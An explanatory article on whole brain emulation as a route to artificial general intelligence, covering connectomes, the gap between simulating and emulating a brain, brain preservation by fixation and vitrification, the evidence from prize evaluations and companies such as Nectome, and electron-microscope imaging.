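# Preserving, slicing and scanning whole brains as a route to artificial general intelligence

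## What digitising a brain means and where the idea came from

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer and run the copy as a program. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave the idea its standard form, which is to scan the structure of one brain in detail and use the scan to build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the version closest to present laboratory practice, the process destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it after death, cut it into extremely thin slices or swell it in a gel, and photograph all of it finely enough to show the contacts between single cells. Software then traces the brain's wiring from the images.

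Neuroscientists would like such copies for experiments they cannot run on living brains, and some people hope that being copied would let them survive in some sense. Copying a brain could also be a route to artificial general intelligence. Human brains have general intelligence, meaning they can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A good enough copy should have it too, even if nobody could explain how it worked.

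### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons, along with supporting cells. A typical neuron has branches called dendrites, which carry signals from other neurons towards the cell body, and a fibre called the axon, which carries the cell's own signal away. In mammals that signal is usually a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. Neurons pass signals to each other at contact points called synapses. At most synapses, the first cell releases a chemical that makes the second more or less likely to fire; at others, known as gap junctions, current flows directly between the cells. Synapses and neurons change with experience, and learning depends on this plasticity.

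A connectome is the complete map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them, though some neuroscientists also use the word for coarser maps that show only how whole regions connect. Mapping every neuron and synapse is hard because the parts are so small. Sandberg and Bostrom put the thinnest axons at about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) or less, which is too narrow for an ordinary light microscope to resolve.

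Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the whole field, compare five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical, 600 gap junctions | whole nervous system, in several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | no total yet | whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
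| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per cubic millimetre of cortex | about one cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone | about one cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected |

Each step, from worm to fly, fly to mouse and mouse to human, multiplies the number of neurons by 400 to 1,300. The record for the largest brain map by number of neurons has risen slightly since that survey. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), published in September 2026, describes the new record holder, a finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Its makers say that mapping a human brain is not yet possible. The human sample in the table is 0.00007% of a brain.

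The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. Goriely concludes that the data support only a range of about 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly affects the feasibility of copying a brain, since a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's on any of these counts. The distribution of neurons may matter more. About 69 of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up only a tenth of its volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex.

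### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between "simulation" and "emulation", which many people use interchangeably. Both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, while a simulation need not reproduce the internal causes.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn to reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely generate a plausible but made-up one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that it was gone. Very many different brains could have written the same diary, so it contains too little information to reconstruct the diarist's. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar point about the suggestion that a recording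 of everything a person sensed and did might be enough to rebuild the brain. They estimated that such a lifelong recording would contain under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A reconstruction would have to specify at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, and where each one belongs among some 10²² possible connections.

The distinction between simulation and emulation can also be stated formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t and I its input. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating brains, because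 even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the original and the copy behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that met this standard would act as the person might have acted, without predicting what the person actually did.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the survey's companion website, lists what a model needs to count as even a minimal emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate synapse-level connectome, diverse cell types, and dynamics as fast as real spiking. A model that meets these requirements may still be a poor copy. By this standard, the "digital twin" of the human brain planned at Stanford is a different sort of project, because its makers plan to train it on data collected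 over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

Large language models are not brain emulations, but whether they count as brain simulators is still unsettled. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that they are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay for general readers, Schons says they are not brain simulators because their architecture is different, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

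### The stages of making a copy

The work falls into six stages.

1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cold or both, so that its membranes and synapses stay where they were.
2. They cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, or expand it in a gel that pulls its fine parts far enough apart for a light microscope to see them.
3. Microscopes image every piece, at a resolution that shows individual synapses.
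4. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people or other software correct its mistakes, which yields the connectome.
5. Modellers turn the connectome into equations, giving each neuron and synapse values for how strongly and how fast it responds.
6. A computer runs the model, linked to a real or virtual body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

This list leaves out recordings of activity in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put these ahead of all the anatomy, because they are needed both to set the values in stage five and to check the finished model. A preserved brain has no activity to record, and no existing method comes close to recording every neuron in a living human brain. Anyone copying a human brain would therefore have to infer what its cells do from their shape, wiring and chemistry, using rules learned in small animals, where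 scientists can measure both these features and the cells' activity. Zanichelli and colleagues regard that inference as an unsolved problem.

### The worm

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of moving a mind out of its brain to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who imagined in 1929 that synthetic parts could replace brain cells one by one without interrupting consciousness. There was no way to do this at the time, and practical work began later, with a worm.

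In the early 1960s the biologist Sydney Brenner, at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, wanted an animal whose nervous system could be described completely, synapse by synapse. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts his search. Brenner thought the fruit fly too complex and chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm a millimetre long that breeds in days. The hermaphrodite, the more common of its two sexes, has exactly 302 neurons. Nichol Thomson cut the worms into long unbroken series of sections for the electron microscope. John White, who joined in 1969, tried to trace the neurons with a room-sized computer, but the job was too big for its 64 kilobytes of memory. He and the technician Eileen Southgate instead traced each neuron by hand through large photographic prints, using fine coloured pens, and the whole project took 15 years.

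*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986), which had the running title "The mind of a worm", gave the first nearly complete wiring diagram of any animal. No single series of sections covered the whole nervous system, so the map was a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. That was tolerable in a species whose members have almost the same wiring, but a composite of several people would not be a copy of any one of them. The map also explained only some of the worm's behaviour. Researchers could work out from the wiring why a touch on the head sends the worm backwards and a touch on the tail sends it forwards, and they confirmed the circuit by killing cells with a laser. Emmons notes that other behaviours were much harder to explain from the diagram.

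### The 2008 roadmap and its central claim

Proposals for human brains followed soon after. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom call the first careful analysis, predicting that a full map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". At about the same time the roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in his book *Mind Children*. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a two-day workshop for specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology, which led to the roadmap the next year.

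Its central claim is that one can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. It would be enough to have a database of all the necessary low-level facts about the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If, for instance, the brain binds ideas together through rhythmic waves of activity that arise from the properties of individual neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce the waves, whether or not the modellers knew that they mattered. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers might therefore learn everything about the parts and their interactions and still gain no insight into how these produce intelligence.

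Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the claim has conditions. Emulation needs some understanding of function, if only to decide which data to collect and to recognise a failed copy. It also needs what they call scale separation, which means that a model can leave out fine detail and still get the large-scale behaviour right. An engineer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits, because the logic does not depend on the electrical details. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies alter large ones. Emulating a brain is feasible only if brains resemble computers in this respect, with some level of detail below which a modeller can safely stop. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. This was a guess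 by people interested enough in the idea to attend, and it covers a very wide range of difficulty.

### What had changed by 2025

Seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues found large gains at nearly every stage. The worm no longer had the only complete connectome; several fly maps existed and whole zebrafish brains were in progress. Automated tracing had improved so much that the cost per neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Expansion of tissue in gels had given light microscopes a way into a field that electron microscopes had had to themselves. Scientists could record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, against a few thousand in 2008. Computer models based on real wiring reproduced a few behaviours of worms and flies, and in March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, said that it had connected a fly brain model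 to a virtual body and planned a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. (One of the survey's five authors holds equity in Eon.)

Researchers had made little progress on working out how much detail a copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved whether a faithful copy needs gap junctions, particular proteins, supporting cells or the slow chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave. No one had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

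### Three questions in one

To call brain copying a route to artificial general intelligence is to make three claims together, and each could be true without the others.

A model low on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success shows only brain-like activity, such as the rhythms of sleep. A model higher up has the full range of human behaviour and the full capacity to learn, and one above that also has the memories and skills of a particular person. To be generally intelligent, a running copy would need the full capacity to learn but not the personal memories, so a copy that kept every memory but lacked the plasticity to learn would fall short.

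The roadmap's central claim implies that copying a brain would not necessarily explain intelligence. Schons is more hopeful, and argues in the Asimov Press essay that by building brains in computers "we will come to understand neuroscience". These positions are compatible if the understanding comes from later experiments on the copy rather than from the copying itself.

It is unclear whether brain emulation would come in time to matter. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might overtake it. In May 2026, the Allen Institute estimated that emulating a human brain was still a few decades away. Schons took up the subject hoping that AI models given human patterns of thought would act more in line with human values, but has become less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly.

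## Preserving the brain: chemical fixation and vitrification

The first step in copying a brain is to stop its structure from changing. Once its blood supply fails, a brain starts to lose its ultrastructure, the fine detail that a microscope would have to record and software would have to trace. Laboratories can halt this loss in two ways. Fixation uses chemicals, usually aldehydes, to cross-link the tissue's molecules, which kills the tissue and holds its structure in place. Vitrification loads the tissue with antifreeze chemicals (cryoprotectants) and cools it until it becomes a glass, without forming ice.

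Some researchers want tissue that can function again after storage. Scanning requires less, because it can use dead tissue whose structure is still present and legible. Future Timeline (2026), a website that follows new technology, describes the field as advancing on two separate paths, one preserving function in small samples and the other preserving structure in whole brains.

### After the blood stops

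A brain without blood runs out of oxygen and fuel. Its neurons can no longer maintain their salt balance or electrical charge. The mitochondria that supply their energy begin to fail, and glutamate, a signalling chemical that is toxic in excess, builds up. Cells swell and eventually digest themselves. Yet some cells survive long enough that researchers have grown living cultures from human brain tissue collected hours after death. They have also found working mitochondria in human cortex up to ten hours after death.

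The blood vessels can become a problem much sooner. The fast way to preserve a brain is perfusion, pumping fluid through its own vessels so that the chemicals arrive everywhere at once. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review of attempts to keep the vessels open, describes how they fail: obstructions form inside them, the cells around them swell, cells in their walls contract, and finally the walls break down. Preservative then reaches some regions and misses others. The deadline for perfusing a brain therefore seems to depend more on the condition of its vessels than on how long its neurons survive. A missed region would be especially harmful to a copy, because every axon that crosses it becomes untraceable there.

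### Ice and antifreeze

Cold slows decay, but ordinary freezing damages tissue because growing ice crystals push it aside. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, photographed this damage in dog tissue that had not absorbed enough cryoprotectant. The tissue had sharp-edged holes up to about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, with nerve fibres squashed between them. The largest holes were about 200 times as wide as the thinnest axons. In earlier experiments on unfixed nerve tissue, freezing caused an obvious loss of synaptic connections.

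Cryoprotectants such as ethylene glycol and dimethyl sulfoxide replace much of the water in the tissue and stop the rest from forming ice crystals. With enough cryoprotectant and fast enough cooling, the liquid thickens until its molecules can no longer move past one another. But a vitrification solution can be more than half cryoprotectant, which is toxic to cells at that concentration.

Perfusing the brain with cryoprotectants also shrinks it, because the blood–brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's vessels, lets water out faster than it lets cryoprotectants in. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critique of recent vitrification work, says that one widely used solution, M22, has about 100 times the osmotic concentration (a measure of how strongly a solution draws water out) of blood plasma. A brain perfused with such a solution loses at least half its weight.

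*Winter is coming* (Bojic, Murray and colleagues, 2021), a review of cryopreservation, lists scaling up to large volumes as one of the field's main challenges, along with ice and toxicity. The middle of a large object cools and warms slowly, which gives ice more time to form. More cryoprotectant would prevent the ice, but it would also be more toxic.

### Tissue that works again

The best evidence that adult brain tissue can survive vitrification comes from *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026), a study from the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. The team cut mouse brains into slices 350 micrometres thick, each containing the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. They soaked the slices in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, up to 30% at 10 °C and then 45% and 59% at −10 °C.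 Next, they cooled the slices at about 130 °C per second on a copper cylinder chilled with liquid nitrogen, and kept them at −150 °C or below for between ten minutes and seven days. They then rewarmed the slices at about 80 °C per second in a bath at −10 °C and washed the cryoprotectant out in stages.

The range of workable cryoprotectant concentrations was narrow. The team needed at least 58% to prevent all ice during cooling, though slices treated with 57% still recovered. At 65%, no ice formed even when the slices warmed slowly, but exposure to that concentration cut the tissue's resting oxygen use to less than half the normal rate.

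To test plasticity, the team measured long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after a burst of strong stimulation. Neuroscientists widely regard it as a basis of learning. The table shows potentiation as the response about an hour after the burst, as a percentage of the response before it.

| Measure | Untreated slices | Cryoprotectant only | Vitrified slices | Slices from vitrified whole brains |
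|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting oxygen use (pmol/min) | 173 | 135 | 131 | 138 |
| Spare respiratory capacity (pmol/min) | 73 | 49 | 51 | 58 |
| Potentiation in area CA1 | 158% | no figure | 138% | no figure |
| Potentiation in the dentate gyrus | 125% | no figure | 148% | 125% |

The cryoprotectant caused nearly all the loss of respiration, and cooling to the temperature of liquid nitrogen caused almost no further loss. Slices that had rested for an hour or more looked like untreated ones under the electron microscope.

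The recovery of function was good but not complete. Potentiation in CA1, one part of the hippocampus, was weaker after vitrification. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but the experiment compared only eight untreated slices with seven vitrified ones, so it could easily have missed a real loss. Potentiation in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, was stronger than normal. CA1 neurons also needed more current to fire. The experiment could test only short-term recovery, because even untreated slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours.

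Whole brains did worse. The team perfused them inside the skull through the main artery from the heart. Raising the concentration gradually, as they had with the slices, dried the brains to 45% of their normal weight and left no measurable response. Alternating full-strength cryoprotectant with a weaker carrier fluid kept them at about 70%. The team then cooled the brains to −140 °C, stored them for up to eight days, warmed them, and cut slices from the hippocampus for testing. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue. The last column of the table covers only those successes, which German and colleagues acknowledge may make the results look better than they are. Short-term changes in synaptic strength were also much weaker than normal, and no brain resumed activity as a whole.

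This method is far from working on a human brain. The mouse brains cooled at around 2.5 °C per second, about fifty times more slowly than the slices, and a human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. German and colleagues say that their cooling and warming method is already close to its size limit.

The most useful result for brain copying may be that activity restarted at all. Nothing in the tissue was moving at −150 °C, so whatever these circuits needed to respond and to strengthen their synapses must have survived as structure. This gives limited support to the assumption behind scanning a preserved brain, since the experiment did not test whether any particular memory survived.

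### Fixing first

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation gives up the brain's function from the start. Aurelia Song and Gregory Fahy developed it at 21st Century Medicine, a cryobiology company in California, and published it in 2015 in a paper that many sources cite as McIntyre and Fahy. They were trying to prevent the brain from shrinking. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, the company could already perfuse a brain with enough cryoprotectant to prevent ice, but this shrank the brain to half its original size and left its fibres too compressed to trace. Fixing the brain first gave the cryoprotectant time to enter slowly.

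The procedure has four steps.

1. A pump perfuses the brain with glutaraldehyde, an aldehyde that neuroscientists routinely use to prepare tissue for electron microscopy. It links proteins to each other and to the cell's internal scaffolding. Most decay stops within minutes, and after an hour the brain can sit at room temperature for days without significant change.
2. The pump adds ethylene glycol in rising concentrations over several hours. The brain does not visibly shrink.
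3. A freezer cools the brain to −135 °C, where it becomes a glass.
4. To examine the brain, technicians warm it, cut it into slices, wash out the ethylene glycol and prepare the tissue for the microscope.

The Register's *Boffins freeze brains, then thaw them* (2016) quotes the 2015 paper as calling preservation in rabbit and pig brains "uniformly excellent". The Foundation, which supports the method, acknowledges that cross-linking makes biological revival impossible and that the only remaining hope is a future copy, which may or may not be the same person.

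### How the prize judges tested it

The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit led by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offered a prize in 2010 for preserving the synaptic connections of an entire mammal brain in a form that could last more than 100 years. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000 for the prize. The foundation also helped to pay for 21st Century Medicine's work, so it was both a funder and a judge, but it published its images and three-dimensional data for others to check.

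The company won the small-mammal prize in February 2016 with a rabbit brain. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the company narrowly beat Shawn Mikula's team at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, whose method stored the brain in plastic instead of in the cold. The Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that Hayworth and Michael Shermer, one of the Foundation's advisers, watched the rabbit operation in September 2015, in which the glutaraldehyde entered the animal's arteries while it was alive.

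The $80,000 large-mammal prize followed in March 2018, for a pig brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes the test. Hayworth saw the solid brain come out of storage at −135 °C, watched technicians cut it up, and found no sign of ice. He took sections away and had one nearly random spot in each of four sections imaged in 3D, using an electron microscope that shaves the sample with an ion beam between pictures. The synapses looked as well preserved as those in other brains prepared for wiring studies. Some cells contained abnormal clumps of fat, but these did not seem to prevent tracing.

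21st Century Medicine says that it preserved the ultrastructure "almost perfectly". The Foundation, which judged the result, says more cautiously that the neurons' branches "appear traceable", meaning that one could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins. This caution is appropriate, because the eight published volumes total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Samples from scattered places are good evidence of general quality, but they could miss a small region that the fixative never reached.

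*Structural brain preservation*, a review of the competing methods, concludes that this is the only method that has been shown to preserve a mammal's connectome and also has an accepted argument that the brain would last a century in storage. The Foundation nevertheless declined to support offering it to patients, because one laboratory success is little evidence of quality control.

### Preserving a brain after death

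The prize-winning procedure began while the animals were alive and under anaesthesia. No country's law allows this for a person, so a human procedure has to begin after a declaration of death, when the vessels are already failing. Song later co-founded Nectome, a start-up that sells brain preservation, and spent years adapting the method.

The early human results were poor. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind uploading service* reported in 2018 that Nectome had started preserving an elderly woman's brain two and a half hours after her death. A later attempt began about 90 minutes after the medically assisted death of a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who had donated his body to research. Nectome considers his the best-preserved whole human brain it has seen, but fluid had collected around the capillaries, the tissue between cell bodies was indistinct,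 and some regions had received no preservative at all. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think its neurons could be traced.

Nectome once hoped for a window of two hours after death, which would have let it work with ordinary hospices. After experiments on rats, it settled on a limit of twelve minutes after a quick death, with an injection of the blood thinner heparin beforehand. It then moved to pigs. The abstract of the resulting preprint, published in March 2026 and reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, puts the limit at about 14 minutes. According to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026), this limit comes from a comparison in which preservation was good after a delay of 14 minutes but showed damage at 18. Shafaq News' *تجربة طبية تنجح بحفظ بنية الدماغ بعد "الموت*, an Arabic report,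 contradicts this and says that tissue would already have begun to break down at 14 minutes.

The figures of 12 and 14 minutes are compatible if Nectome is allowing a safety margin, or if rats and pigs differ slightly. Neither figure is a measured limit for humans, whose vessels may be old or diseased. The company says surgeons can connect the pump to a pig in four and a half minutes.

Nectome also stores its brains at about −32 °C instead of −135 °C, which is too warm for the tissue to become a glass. The cryoprotectant keeps ice from forming, but molecules can still move and react, so the tissue will last a century only if those reactions are slow enough. Garrood and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that most reactions slow by half for every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, a century at −32 °C would age a brain about as much as two years and eight months at room temperature. The rule may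 be too pessimistic, since some tissue has lasted better in the cold than it predicts.

The company has tested resistance to ageing in one rat. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making organisation, watched Song preserve the animal after a five-minute wait simulating surgery. The process took nine hours. Song then put half of the brain in a freezer at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C overnight. Critch randomly picked four slices from each half, had a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, image them, and consulted several neuroscientists. He judged both halves traceable and almost equal in quality, and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome received. By the same rule of thumb, twelve hours at 60 °C equals about eight days at room temperature, or less than ten months at −32 °C. The test shows that fixed tissue is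 robust, but it simulates only a small part of the century that the Foundation's prize required.

### Vitrification without fixation

Fahy's group has continued to work on vitrifying brains without aldehydes, which in principle leaves biological revival possible. Its 2026 preprint examines how shrinkage affects the tissue. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, rabbit brains perfused with M22, vitrified and rewarmed showed no visible ice damage but had shrunk enough to "distort and obscure" their anatomy.

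The group then tried to reverse the shrinkage. They perfused other rabbit brains with M22 and diluted it to one of three lower concentrations before fixing the tissue. In the images described in *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, tissue at 5 molar (a measure of concentration) was still badly shrunken. At 3 molar the neurons looked more normal and their synapses were visible, but there were unexplained white gaps and places where it was unclear whether there was one fibre or two. At 1 molar some neurons had "exploded", which the group attributes to removing the cryoprotectant too quickly. They say they have since solved this problem by adding substances that balance the pressure, even when they wash out all the M22, but the preprint does not include the data.

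The human evidence comes from one 73-year-old man with terminal cancer. His brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died, then spent three hours cooled but without blood flow. The group perfused it with M22, took small samples from the cortex and kept them in liquid nitrogen for four years. Electron microscopy of still-shrunken samples showed synapses and mostly intact cells. Partly rehydrated samples regained normal cell shapes, but the group examined them only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the wiring is traceable.

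In the Erlangen mouse experiments, hippocampal tissue recovered its function after the brain had dried to about 70% of its normal weight, but not after it had dried to 45%, and German and colleagues warn against maximising dehydration. These results give a reason to doubt the view of some cryonics practitioners that a shrunken brain is a sign of good perfusion. However, they concern function, and tissue that can no longer work might still keep a readable structure.

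### Soaking instead of pumping

Most donated brains reach a laboratory many hours or days after death, when perfusion is unreliable. The alternative is to remove the brain and soak it. Garrood and colleagues, several of whom work at Apex Neuroscience, which runs a brain bank in Oregon, did this with three human brains collected 46 to 117 hours after death. They kept the brains in formalin, a standard fixative, for at least a month, then in solutions of 10%, 30% and 50% ethylene glycol, the last with added sugar. They tracked the chemicals' spread inwards with X-ray CT scans, and the readings did not level off until day 276. White matter, which consists largely of fat-insulated axons, took longest.

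The holes that the team found in dog brain were in white matter that had soaked for only a few days before freezing. When the team soaked the tissue for longer and added glutaraldehyde, the holes did not appear. Two people who did not know which samples had been frozen gave the frozen samples an average score of 2.1 on a five-point scale, where 1 was best, and gave samples that had stayed in fixative an average of 2.5. With six samples in each group, this rules out only a large harmful effect.

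Soaking avoids the problem of blocked vessels, but it cannot repair damage from the hours before the fixative arrives. The team did not examine tissue from the three human brains under a microscope, so the state of their ultrastructure is unknown. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) had earlier noted, in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, that imperfect preservation is common in brain banks and makes electron-microscope images hard to interpret. Soaking looks like a good way to store a well-fixed brain for a long time, but it does not ensure that the brain is well fixed to begin with.

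### What counts as preserved

Researchers disagree about how good preservation has to be. Hayworth counts a brain as preserved only if one can trace its connections. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, he says he based this standard on the best available models of how brains store memories in their structure. He thinks anyone should have evidence that a method meets this standard before using it on people. Song agrees, and argues that one should assume a brain is untraceable until images show otherwise, because there are many ways to make a brain untraceable and few ways to avoid it.

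Supporters of traditional cryonics use a looser test. They consider a person irreversibly dead only when no technology, present or future, could recover the information in the brain. On this view, a shrunken brain may still contain every connection even if current microscopes cannot trace them, so failing Hayworth's test would show only the limits of those microscopes. The rabbit tissue lends this some support, because structures that were illegible at full shrinkage became clearer when the tissue was rehydrated.

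Both sides have a point, because an unreadable image can conceal either intact or broken wiring. Whether the wiring could be recovered depends on whether two brains that were wired differently in life would still differ after the damage. Tissue that has only been compressed could pass that test. Tissue in which membranes have dissolved, or ice has torn fibres apart and moved the ends, may not, because different wirings could leave the same remains. Researchers can test now whether wiring is traceable, but they cannot yet check claims about what unknown future methods will recover.

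The stricter standard applies to brain copying as a practical project. Software has to trace billions of cells through the images, and it would fail on tissue where an expert can't trace the cells in one small sample. Waiting for better reconstruction methods would add another unsolved problem to the project.

Traceability may be too weak a standard because it concerns only the wiring. If building a working copy also requires knowing which proteins sit at each synapse, the preserved brain must retain those proteins too. Hayworth thinks aldehyde fixation probably keeps key molecules such as ion channels in place, but the prize tests did not cover them.

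### Scheduled deaths and interested parties

A limit of twelve or fourteen minutes rules out most natural deaths. The team has to be in the building with its equipment ready, so in practice the patient must die at an arranged time. Nectome therefore plans to work with terminally ill people who choose medical assistance in dying. According to the essay *Nectome*, this is legal in more than a dozen US jurisdictions, including Oregon. The patient must swallow the drugs, and the surgeons must wait for a declaration of death.

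Even where assisted dying is legal, official procedures after death can delay preservation long enough for the brain to decay. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with ALS who asked for her brain to be preserved after an assisted suicide in Germany. German law treats such a death as non-natural, so the police and the public prosecutor had to release her body first. Doctors recovered the brain 20 hours after she died. A sample still contained recognisable synapses, but the tissue around them was full of holes. In two similar cases, the delay was more than 24 hours and the decay was visible to the naked eye. The paper proposes a single hospital pathway for assisted dying, organ donation and brain preservation, which would require changes to German law.

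Such a pathway raises the worry that people might die earlier in order to be preserved well. German and colleagues suggest independent review and the right to withdraw at any point. Heparin, a blood thinner, also raises concerns because a doctor must give it before death and it does nothing for the patient's symptoms. In a survey of US physicians reported by epocrates, a medical information service, 70.7% supported giving blood thinners to aid preservation, though only 27.9% found eventual revival somewhat or very plausible.

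Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Nectome produced the pig preprint, the rat demonstration and the human images, and it is selling the procedure. 21st Century Medicine developed both the fixed and unfixed methods. The Erlangen hospital runs its own archive of preserved brains. The prize evaluation is the strongest outside check, but it applies only to animals that were alive when fixation began. João Pedro de Magalhães, a biologist at the University of Birmingham who co-wrote *Winter is coming*, told reporters that Nectome's technique is closer to a way of storing tissue for research than to a path to immortality.

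Research tissue of that kind could be enough for copying a brain to build artificial general intelligence. A research project could begin with a single volunteer in good general health who dies a few steps from the operating table, whereas a company has to succeed with nearly every client's brain, including old and diseased ones. Nobody has yet shown that even one whole human brain is traceable.

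## Slicing the brain and imaging it with electron microscopes

To get a connectome from a preserved brain, a laboratory must image all of it finely enough to follow every neuron. The established method is volume electron microscopy, which builds a three-dimensional image from pictures of thousands of successive thin layers. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, a 2025 review, reports that this method produced every complete whole-brain connectome so far: those of the worm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and a small marine worm called *Platynereis dumerilii*.

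### How fine the images must be

A light microscope blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart, the width of a small synapse, and its resolution is worse in depth. Electron microscopes can resolve fractions of a nanometre, which is finer than laboratories need to trace the wiring. Finer images take longer to record and more space to store, so laboratories look for the coarsest image from which they can still trace it.

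Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scans need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel, the smallest cube of tissue in an image. Synapses alone might allow larger voxels, since most are between 200 and 800 nanometres wide, although the gap between the two cells a synapse connects is only 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons need smaller voxels because they are only about 50 nanometres wide and often run pressed against one another, so software can tell them apart only by the membranes between them. Such an axon is five voxels wide at 10 nanometres per voxel, and two or three at 20. At 50, it would be one voxel wide, and its membrane would blur into its neighbour's.

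Tracing must also follow an axon correctly through every layer it crosses. With layers 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them, and a mistake in any one can attach the rest of the axon to the wrong cell.

Voxels are often deeper than they are wide. A common format has pixels 4 nanometres across in sections 40 nanometres thick. Each voxel covers 640 cubic nanometres, compared with 512 for an 8-nanometre cube, so the two formats produce similar amounts of data. However, axons can be harder to trace in the thicker sections. A thin axon that runs flat within a section may appear in only one or two images, which makes it hard to separate from whatever lies just above or below. An axon that runs straight through the sections is easier to follow because it appears as a crisp dot in each one.

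Even a resolution of 10 nanometres is too coarse for gap junctions, where the two cells' membranes are only about 2 nanometres apart. Zanichelli and colleagues describe these electrical connections as difficult to recover from electron microscopy alone. A map can therefore include every chemical synapse and still lack electrical connections between neurons.

### Staining and embedding

Brain tissue consists mostly of light elements that scatter electrons about equally, so an untreated slice shows very little. Technicians soak the fixed tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which bind to the fats in membranes and give each cell a dark outline. They then replace the water with a solvent and the solvent with liquid resin, which hardens into a block firm enough to slice.

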